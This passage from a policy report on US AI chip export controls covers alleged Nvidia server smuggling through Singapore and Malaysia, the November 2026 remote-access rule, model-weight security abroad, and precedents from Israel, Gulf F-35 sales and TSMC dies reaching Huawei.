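| Super Micro case: all servers bought | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion | 71,000 | Often Taiwan, then an unnamed Southeast Asian country |
| Super Micro case: servers diverted in three weeks | April to May 2025 | At least $510 million | 15,000 | The same |
| Earthmade case | 2023 to 2024 | Over $300 million | 9,000 | Malaysia and Singapore |
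| Los Angeles case | October 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions | 600 to 2,600 | Singapore and Malaysia |
| Florida case, first two shipments | Between September 2023 and November 2025 | Not given | 400 (actual count) | Malaysia and Thailand |

The rows can't be added up, because the $1 billion estimate may include some of the Super Micro servers. The conversion is also crude. Newer chips cost more than $35,000, which would lower the count, and some of Earthmade's servers held RTX 4090s and 5090s, graphics cards that are much cheaper and less useful for training large models.

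Even so, the amounts are large enough to matter. If smugglers kept up the $1 billion rate for a year, they would move about 114,000 chips. If all of them were H100s, those chips would have about 13 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

The share that went through Singapore and Malaysia is unknown. The firmest public figure for alleged traffic through the two countries is somewhat more than $300 million, or roughly 10,000 chips, from the Earthmade and Los Angeles cases combined. The total could approach $3 billion if the unnamed country in the Super Micro case is Singapore or Malaysia and nearly all of the servers in that case reached China, but the March 2026 charges do not establish either point.

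### The Los Angeles case

The smaller of the two prosecutions involved ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, its two owners founded the company shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the chips they allegedly exported. Prosecutors charged them in August 2025.

ALX allegedly sent at least 21 shipments to shipping companies and freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The label on a December 2024 shipment allegedly misdescribed the chips inside. Exporting those chips to China required a license, which ALX never applied for. The companies named as recipients did not pay for the goods. Instead, ALX received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

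The alleged lie was mainly to the US government, about where the chips were going. Customs officers in Singapore or Malaysia could have noticed that a freight forwarder, which has no use for AI chips, kept receiving them and sending them on. But the false label would have made the chips harder to spot, and the officers had no easy way to see the most suspicious fact, that the money came from China.

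Investigators compared export records, business records and company websites. They then searched ALX's office and seized the owners' phones, which allegedly held messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade American law. By the time of the search, the alleged scheme had been running for almost three years. The department credits BIS and the FBI with the investigation and does not mention a tip from the government of Singapore or Malaysia.

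### Earthmade Computer

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, another Los Angeles-area company. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors accuse him of using "false paperwork and shipments through third countries" to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official also alleged that Lui had sold to the Chinese government.

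Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes one transaction. In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered the 27 servers from an American manufacturer, and they went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list indicated that the servers contained controlled chips that could not go to China without a license. In March, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

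Lui and others are accused of lying to American manufacturers by giving them false documents about who would use the servers and where. The Malaysian authorities, however, may have had fairly accurate information. The packing list identified the chips as controlled, and within about two months of the order an official knew where they had gone.

That email is the most awkward evidence against Malaysia, but it doesn't show that the government tolerated smuggling. The official may have asked about the servers because he was suspicious, and he may have told the Americans what he learned. He may also have had no Malaysian law to enforce, because the rules against sending the servers on to China were American.

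*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) also reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn money by carrying other people's goods, so such large payments to a computer seller give a Malaysian bank or financial regulator good reason to ask who the real buyer is.

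Rajaraman and colleagues say that investigators reconstructed both California cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had moved. Lui was arrested almost 33 months after the order for the 27 servers. By then, a buyer in China could have used the chips for most of their working life.

### Megaspeed

The case that has most damaged Singapore's reputation involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based there that worked with Nvidia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive,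 Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The joint statement does not give the inspection's result. It also came out almost a year and a half later, when the case was already attracting a lot of public attention.

The planned blacklisting of Megaspeed took effect on November 23, 2026, when BIS added the company to the Entity List, as The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) lists the seven companies affected, of which three are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. BIS will review applications to supply them with a presumption of denial. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any diversion had occurred. The listing can stop these companies from getting new chips,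 but it does not recover chips already supplied.

The more serious accusation came on December 8, when prosecutors unsealed new charges in the Super Micro case. They accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, of arranging shipments of Nvidia servers to China and using his companies to hide that some orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The $2.5 billion figure covers the whole alleged scheme, not just Megaspeed's purchases.

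Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is "legitimate and lawful." Shao is a fugitive. Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, but one of his original co-defendants pleaded guilty in October, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). That plea makes the wider scheme better established than the part involving Megaspeed.

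Super Micro, which prosecutors also have not charged, blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. But the $510 million of servers allegedly went to China that April and May. If both accounts are right, cutting off a suspicious customer did not stop the scheme, because orders could go through another company.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026) reports that he did acknowledge smuggling to China. He is not a neutral witness, because Megaspeed was Nvidia's partner and he had a personal relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia has also delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export control violations.

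Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed that Alice Huang had access to his phone and computer. Some American officials suspect that she had links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. If the officials are right, her access may have put Nvidia's technical information at risk. No export rule for Singapore would have prevented this, because the access came through the chief executive himself.

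### What Singapore and Malaysia did

Singapore cooperated with the American inspection and opened its own investigation. Its police investigated Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases but found insufficient evidence of an offense, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police are still investigating the company and six other people.

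The suspected offense was making a false declaration. Singapore had taken a similar approach in February 2025, when it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. Charging people with deception lets Singapore act against smugglers even when the onward shipment breaks only American law. But the police have to prove that someone deceived the supplier, which is difficult if the supplier's own staff were involved, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

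Malaysia began requiring a permit in July 2025 for anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. The rule fills an important gap by giving Malaysian customs officers a local law to enforce, but it came after the alleged Earthmade shipments. It also does little by itself against smugglers who mislabel the chips. To catch them, officers have to open boxes and be able to recognize an AI server.

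Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries intensified their investigations in November 2026 and that a Chinese national has been charged over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips each, those servers would have held about 7,300 chips. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. Because the Super Micro scheme allegedly involved thousands of dummy servers, the audit will be convincing only if outsiders run it.

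Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has produced many enforcement results yet. Singapore's best-known suspect was let off with a warning, and the United States had begun investigating her company the year before American and Singaporean officers inspected it together. A government that found such cases by itself would be a stronger partner than one that helps after Washington asks. That help is still valuable, because American agents can't enter a warehouse in Singapore on their own authority.

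### Who was responsible

Most of the people accused in these cases are private traders, brokers and company employees, and many worked in the United States. ALX and Earthmade were in California, Janford was in Florida and got its chips from an electronics company in Alabama, and Super Micro's co-founder sat on the board of an American manufacturer. Prosecutors have not charged any Singaporean or Malaysian official in these cases.

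This is fairly strong evidence that the two countries were unable to stop smuggling, and much weaker evidence that they were unwilling to. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before sending them to China, and an honest government could easily miss that.

The American side had better chances to stop the chips. A supplier could have asked why a real estate company wanted A100s, though in the Florida case prosecutors say the supplier was part of the conspiracy. Officials could also have compared the foreign buyers named on ALX's export papers with the companies that paid. The Daily Signal describes another case, in which three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of companies in Thailand. According to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities, and the purchases appear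 to have fallen through. These American sellers gave their warning before the servers left, which is much better than tracing the route afterward.

But the two governments' willingness to cooperate is open to some doubt. Both countries earn money from trade and data centers, which gives them a reason not to check buyers too closely. Malaysia in particular should explain what happened after the March 2024 email. If the official passed it on, the email is evidence that cooperation worked, but if he ignored it, the problem was more than a shortage of customs officers.

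The two countries' help also matters after a scheme is discovered. BIS can fine a foreign broker on its own, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, a criminal arrest abroad depends on extradition. Shao and one of the Super Micro defendants are still at large. Local prosecutions would therefore deter brokers who never travel to the United States. Better location checks on the chips would also help because they don't depend on a broker's paperwork.

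### Comparison with the Gulf

None of these cases involves chips leaving the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but the evidence is too limited to show that the Gulf states protect American chips better than Singapore and Malaysia do.

The Gulf has had fewer chips that could be smuggled, because its buyers needed licenses from 2023 and most Malaysian buyers did not until November 2026. A smuggler choosing between the two would have picked Malaysia however strict its customs service was. The Gulf's cleaner history may therefore owe more to American licensing, which G42 is no longer subject to, than to Emirati or Saudi enforcement.

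Cases can also take years to become public. If someone diverted servers from Abu Dhabi in July 2026 and the case took as long to surface as the Earthmade order, the public would not learn of it until around April 2029. Many of the known cases began with sellers in California or Florida, where American agents could search offices and seize phones. Those agents would find it much harder to investigate a company whose chairman is the host country's national security adviser.

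A simple calculation shows how little silence proves when detection is poor. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone has already diverted chips from the Gulf, and that only one such diversion in ten would be public by now. The chance that a diversion has happened, given that nobody has reported one, is:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18 percent

The lack of public reports has barely changed the estimate. But if eight in ten diversions would be public by now, the same lack of reports would cut the chance that chips were diverted to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the long delays in the California cases suggest that the real chance of early detection is closer to the one in the first example.

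The comparison also covers only chips that physically move. The shipping records that helped expose ALX and Earthmade would not reveal a Chinese company renting chips in a Gulf data center.

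## Whether China can use the chips remotely or take the models they run

A partner can keep every American server in its data center and still fail to stop China from using the chips or taking the models they run. A Chinese laboratory can rent the servers remotely, train a model on them and transfer the model to China. Someone with access to the data center or its network can also copy an American company's model.

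### How a Chinese company rents computing power abroad

In the simplest arrangement, a Chinese AI company rents Nvidia servers owned by a cloud company in, say, Malaysia. The AI company's engineers log in from China, upload their code and training data, run the job and download the result. Downloading a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

The Chinese company can instead have a foreign subsidiary buy the servers and put them in someone else's data center, whose owner supplies only space, power and cooling. To hide its involvement, it can rent through a shell company or a reseller.

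| Arrangement | What the operator sees | What the host government sees | What Washington sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents openly | The contract, the payments and how many chips the customer uses | Little, unless it asks the operator | Little, unless the operator reports it or applies for a license |
| A Chinese subsidiary buys servers and houses them locally | The subsidiary's name and how much power it uses | Import papers and the company register | Export records, and a license application if anyone files one |
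| A shell company rents for a hidden Chinese customer | The shell's name, its payments and where its users log in from | The company register, if the shell is local | Little, apart from intelligence |

The host government knows so little partly because it doesn't try to find out. A government that requires banks to identify their customers could require cloud companies to do the same, and it would then know nearly as much as the cloud companies do.

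### Why renting was legal

For most of the AI boom, a Chinese company that rented chips abroad broke no American export rule. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In BIS's view, an export took place when hardware, software or controlled technology reached the customer, and someone who only used a remote computer received none of these.

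The November 2023 license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent did not cover renting. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips, but its parent could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

Washington then made the status of the 2023 requirement uncertain. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that in January 2025, BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the Diffusion Rule's new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting worry that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses.

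The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion on May 12, 2026, by finding that BIS's announcement was itself a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), who report the finding in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

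On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. A spokesperson said BIS was only clarifying an existing rule. That may be legally correct, but if exporters still had to ask about the requirement after a year, it can't have been much of a barrier. Washington was more to blame for this lapse than Malaysia was. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped over that period.

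In the guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security also told "bona fide operators of data centers" that they did not have to stop using or servicing the chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that the bureau did not define the term.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its remote access rule on November 15, 2026, the day before President Trump left for the Philippines and China, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

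The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The White House's involvement may give the rule more political weight, but it is complicated, and BIS now has to enforce it even though other agencies wrote it.

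The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data center that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to a Chinese company. It identifies Chinese companies by their headquarters or ultimate parent, as the 2023 requirement does. It covers both direct and indirect access, including access through resellers. BIS will review applications case by case, so it has not committed to refusing them.

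"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of computing power that the Diffusion Rule used for its quotas. By the figures used earlier, that is:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 B300s, or slightly more than four of Nvidia's standard racks

A customer who ran 750 H100s for a year at 40 percent of their top speed would complete about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, it would take more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The threshold therefore allows customers to run existing models and train modest ones, but a Chinese customer could not train a model of that size at one data center without a license.

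A customer could get around the threshold by renting from several data centers. The rule adds together "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two data centers with different owners and no such links would probably count separately.

It also matters whose use counts toward the threshold. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity," while Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate for "companies." If BIS counts each customer separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of 20 unrelated Chinese companies, or 14,000 chips in all, without a license. If BIS adds the customers together, the second customer would put the data center over the limit. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be major issues in the public comments, which BIS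 is accepting until January 19, 2027.

Two other provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- **Later changes of use.** If a data center starts supplying a significant volume to Chinese companies after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a license, even if someone else originally imported them.
- **Chips inside foreign products.** Foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content often fall outside the EAR. That exception does not apply here.

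But liability under the new rule depends on what the supplier knows. Under the 2023 requirement, as BIS confirmed it in May, an exporter could be liable for selling the most powerful chips to a Chinese-owned buyer even if it did not know who owned the buyer, according to Hogan Lovells. Under the new rule, an operator has a defense if it made the required checks on its customers but was fooled by a convincing shell company. That is fair to the operator, but it also makes convincing shell companies more useful to Chinese buyers.

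The largest exemption is for "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products or videos that an online retailer or social media company shows its users. BIS says they do not pose the same security threat. Without a license, ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend TikTok videos, although the same chips can also train a language model. A cloud company can easily record that ByteDance used 5,000 chips for a month, but it would need much closer access to confirm what the chips were used for.

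Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, so they can continue until about February 17, 2027. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against those that continue after that without one. Losing future chips is a serious threat mainly to operators that plan to expand. Operators might also challenge some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable."

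### Whether the rule covers G42 and other approved companies in the UAE

In July 2026, BIS let approved companies in the UAE receive AI chips without the license that their location would otherwise require. The November license requirement almost certainly applies to these companies, because it depends on what a data center does with the chips and BIS applies it to data centers "wherever located." The rule's opening summary lists an exemption for recommender systems but none for the UAE.

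The control on remote access also covers American companies in the UAE. The November rule exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent from its new license requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, as long as exporters report the shipments. But BIS does not exempt them from the control on remote access, so G42 would still be subject to it if it became an American company.

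Just Security was therefore right to say in July that limits on Chinese remote access no longer applied to G42's new chips. For about four months, no published rule stopped G42 from renting those chips to a Chinese customer. The November rule closed most of that gap, including for chips that had arrived in the meantime.

The new rule may not have restored all the restrictions in G42's earlier license. The Commerce Department never published that license's conditions, which could have banned all Chinese use. The new rule permits Chinese use of up to about 300 B300s, less than 1 percent of the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 in 2025. G42 has to apply for a license if it crosses that threshold. The more serious weakness is that the July approval does not require G42 to send BIS the usage records that would show whether it had.

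### How much Chinese companies use chips abroad

There is no reliable public count of the chips Chinese laboratories use abroad, but a hypothetical case shows what losing access to them could mean. Suppose a Chinese laboratory gets half of its computing power from chips abroad, and the time it needs for a new model is inversely proportional to its computing power. If it lost the overseas chips, each new model would take twice as long. The second assumption is crude, because researchers also need time to think and the laboratory could use its remaining chips more efficiently.

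Sales figures give only a rough sense of the scale of remote access, because a "sale to China" could mean a server shipped there or one that a Chinese customer used in Southeast Asia. The Information has linked more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive. At the earlier price of $35,000 a chip, that would be about 200,000 chips.

The November rule will probably not cut off many Chinese companies completely, because some will get licenses, some will stay below the threshold, and some will hide behind intermediaries. If leading Chinese laboratories release new models much more slowly in 2027, that would be some evidence that operators and host governments are enforcing the rule.

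### What protects model weights in a foreign data center

A company that runs its model in Abu Dhabi has to put a working copy of the weights there. The weights of any model that OpenAI runs at Stargate UAE will therefore be within reach of whoever controls the building.

The Diffusion Rule would have placed export controls on some of these weights, those of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models," according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private. Controlling weights that anyone can download would have achieved little. The rule would also have set baseline security obligations for validated data centers from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

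BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it removed the separate control category for model weights from its regulations. Restrictions on particular recipients and military uses can still apply to them.

A license requirement would have given BIS a say before an American company moved its weights abroad, and so a chance to insist on better security, though it would not have stopped a thief. The company now decides mostly for itself. It has a strong commercial reason to protect its best models, but it would not bear all the harm to national security if China obtained one.

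When BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers in October 2024, it required the host country's government to assure the United States that technology received under the program would be "safe and secure," Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The July 2026 approvals for companies in the UAE came with no such published assurance. An assurance can't prevent theft, but it makes clear that the host government is responsible if its own officials are involved.

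Most of the protection is therefore practical. Operators encrypt stored weights, limit who can reach them, and log what staff do. They can also limit how fast data leaves the building. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to copy, which gives a security team time to notice. These measures work best against outside hackers and dishonest employees. They are weaker against someone who controls the site, because the processors must be able to read the weights while the model runs. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory, but a determined state with years of physical access is much harder to stop than a thief who gets in briefly.

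A host state also has legal powers that hackers lack. It can enter a building under its own security laws, cancel an engineer's visa, or order local staff to cooperate and keep quiet about it, in which case the American company might never learn of the order. An employee in Abu Dhabi who received such an order could be punished there for refusing and prosecuted in the United States for obeying.

There is no public evidence that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has taken an American company's model weights. If either did, it would have more reason to use them for its own AI industry than to give them to China, because it could lose access to future chips if the weights leaked there. But Chinese intelligence could try to steal a Gulf company's copy, which would probably be less well guarded than the original. Just Security's July warning about Washington's reduced visibility in the Gulf applied to weights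 as well as chips. The November rule doesn't address that concern for weights because it covers the use of chips, not the theft of models.

The most dependable protection is to keep the weights of the most advanced models in the United States and run older models abroad, so that a theft does less damage. Even this would not stop distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. A Chinese laboratory needs only a customer account to do this, and it can open one under another name from anywhere.

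### What Washington itself lets China use

The November rule controls exports, so it does not apply to data centers in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has quietly let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil, including under President Biden. A Malaysian official could reasonably ask why a Chinese company needs a license to rent the chips in Johor but not in Virginia. One answer is that American investigators can demand records from a company in Virginia. But that helps only if they do, and the customer still keeps the model it trains.

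Washington also permits some direct sales. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews them case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, and the eligible chips include Nvidia's H200, according to a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

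The exporter must certify that there are enough chips for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer needs procedures for screening its customers and preventing unauthorized remote access. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive up to 500,000. Since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, that would be more than 600 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

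These sales weaken the case for stopping a partner from renting out H200s. Renting is arguably safer than selling, because an operator can end a contract but can't easily recover a chip from China. Licensing sales still has some value, since it lets BIS refuse buyers linked to the Chinese military and limit the total sold. A smuggler or a careless cloud company would add to the approved supply and might serve buyers that BIS had refused.

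Guarding newer chips, such as the GB300s approved for the Gulf, achieves much more, because renting them abroad would give a Chinese laboratory access to chips that the January policy does not let it buy. Direct sales of H200s to China also make American model weights more worth stealing, because a laboratory that can buy the chips legally has the hardware to run a stolen model.

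## What earlier cases with Israel, the UAE, Taiwan and South Korea show

The Gulf states have held large numbers of American AI chips for only a short time, so there is little record to judge them by. Israel, Taiwan and South Korea, however, have worked with the United States on weapons or chips for decades, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia have both tried to buy the F-35, an advanced American stealth fighter. These cases bear on the claims, made in the debate over chips, that allies protect technology better than other partners do and that American pressure can change a partner's conduct.

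### Israel's radar aircraft

In 1996, Israel agreed to fit the Phalcon, an early-warning radar, to four Russian-supplied aircraft for China in a deal worth about $1 billion, according to *Israel Rebuffs U.S. Demand To Cancel China Arms Deal* (Boese, 2000). American officials warned that the radar, which had a range of up to 250 miles, could affect the military balance between China and Taiwan. China had no airborne system of this kind.

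Under American law, Washington could not forbid the sale. In November 1999, a State Department spokesman said there was "no reason to believe" the radar contained any US-controlled technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal* (1999).

Washington had to rely on pressure instead. Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Barak resisted at first, even when President Clinton raised the sale with him in person, but canceled it in July 2000. A year later, his successor, Ariel Sharon, told China's president that Israel would not reconsider. Israel then prepared to negotiate compensation for China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China* (2001).

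The Phalcon case suggests that a close partner may be willing to arm an American rival. But the radar was Israeli technology, so the sale is weak evidence of how carefully Israel guards American secrets.

### The Harpy drones and Israel's new law

After the cancellation, the United States and Israel disagreed again over Israeli arms sales to China. In the 1990s Israel had sold China as many as 100 Harpys, drones that patrol an area and attack any radar that switches on. In 2004, China sent Harpy parts back to Israel for work. American officials called the work an upgrade that used technology the United States had shared, while Israel called it maintenance. One Israeli official said there was "nothing American" in the drones, according to DefenceTalk, a military news site. Neither government published evidence that would settle the question.

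The United States and Israel also disagreed about what Israel had promised. After the Phalcon dispute, Israel had agreed to consult Washington about such deals, and in January 2003 it assured American officials that it would sell China nothing that could harm US security. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*, Washington considered the Harpy work a new deal that needed its approval, while Israel considered it part of the original contract, which predated the promises.

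This time the United States imposed sanctions. It suspended cooperation with Israel on the Joint Strike Fighter, the project that produced the F-35, and on other military technology. According to Space Daily's *US Demands Answers From Israel Over China Arms Sales* (2005), the United States also demanded details of more than 60 recent Israeli deals with China and wanted Israel to confiscate the parts, which belonged to China. By late June 2005, Israel had reportedly canceled the work.

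In August 2005, the United States and Israel signed a classified memorandum on Israel's future arms trade with certain countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*. Israel set up a Defense Export Controls Agency in 2006 and passed a Defense Export Control Law in 2007. The agency belongs to the Defense Ministry, which had strongly influenced Israel's technology dealings with China under the old system, according to *Between Beijing and Washington*, a study of those transfers. So the reform did not make export control independent of the ministry.

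Washington changed Israel's arms trade with China, but Israel kept its civilian ties to the country. A Chinese state-owned company has operated a new container port in Haifa since 2021, although American officials worried about Chinese access to a city where US Navy ships dock.

American pressure on Israel worked, but only on the second attempt. Israel's promises after the Phalcon dispute left room for an argument about older contracts. The second settlement included a written agreement, a law and an agency to enforce it. Israel had a lot to lose because it received billions of dollars in American military aid each year. The UAE pays for its own weapons, so Washington has less leverage of that kind.

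### Why the UAE did not get the F-35

In November 2020, the State Department approved the sale of up to 50 F-35s to the UAE for about $10.4 billion, according to DefenceTalk's *UAE to buy 50 F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. The jets were the largest part of a $23.4 billion arms package.

American officials feared that China could learn about the aircraft through the UAE's 5G network and its military contacts with China. The UAE had chosen Huawei in 2019 to supply the network, with hundreds of cell towers, and the Chinese equipment might collect information about the jets. The UAE's direct military contacts with China included Chinese military flights that unloaded crates in early 2021, according to the Washington Institute. The suspected Chinese military port near Abu Dhabi added to these fears.

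Washington sought assurances that China would not gain access to the F-35 through its relations with the UAE. It reportedly wanted the UAE to remove Huawei equipment by 2027, when deliveries were due to begin. The UAE asked for more time to find equally affordable replacements, according to Overt Defense's *US still willing to go forwards with UAE F-35 sale* (2021).

In December 2021 the UAE froze the talks, citing "technical requirements." It had already stopped work at the port, though its diplomatic adviser Anwar Gargash said "these facilities were not really military facilities," according to C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks* (2022).

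American pressure therefore had a limited effect. The UAE paused one building project, apparently for no more than about a year, but it would not replace a national phone network on Washington's schedule, even to get the F-35. It later accepted much narrower demands about G42's data centers. Cost may explain most of the difference, since removing Huawei from one company is far cheaper than removing it from a whole country.

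Washington was also inconsistent about Huawei. According to the Washington Institute, South Korea was the only F-35 partner that had not restricted Huawei or chosen other 5G suppliers. The institute thought a complete break with China was largely unfeasible for South Korea. That may be a reasonable judgment about a treaty ally, but an alliance does not make Huawei equipment safer. NATO membership also did not stop the United States from expelling Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian air defense systems.

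### The Saudi request

Saudi Arabia was more successful in seeking F-35s. President Trump announced in November 2025 that the United States would sell it the jets. In September 2026, the State Department approved the sale of 48 aircraft and 49 engines for $24.3 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had raised doubts about Saudi Arabia similar to those about the UAE. Its analysts examined Chinese military access to Saudi bases and questioned whether American and Saudi officials could secure the sites that would house the jets. It was also unclear whether Saudi Arabia would limit Chinese contact with those sites or remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology*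 (2026) summarizes a New York Times account of these concerns, which relied on American officials. According to the same account, China has sold Saudi Arabia ballistic missiles and helped it develop factories to make its own.

The State Department notified Congress of the sale one day after the Times published its story. The department said the jets would help Saudi Arabia deter threats. Representative Krishnamoorthi objected that the sale could put "the crown jewels of American military technology" within China's reach, according to i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Congress had 30 days to review the sale, but the House was in recess until November.

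Washington could still add security conditions before it delivers any jets to Saudi Arabia, as it tried to do with the UAE. But it approved the sale while its analysts were asking whether Saudi Arabia would accept the most important conditions. The decision came during a war with Iran, as did the UAE's upgrade for AI chips two months earlier. The two F-35 cases suggest that Washington's standard depends on both the buyer's ties to China and how much Washington needs the buyer.

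### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

The largest known leak of AI chip hardware came from Taiwan, one of America's most capable technology partners. TSMC says it has filled no orders for Huawei since September 2020, when tighter American rules took effect. But in October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations.

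The die matched a design that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching the Sophgo design.

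Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million processors. That is more than the 800,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025, many of which may have contained these dies. TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in 910Cs in October 2025, a year after TSMC stopped the shipments. By comparison, the Earthmade and Los Angeles smuggling cases involved roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips, though each was probably more powerful than one of these dies.

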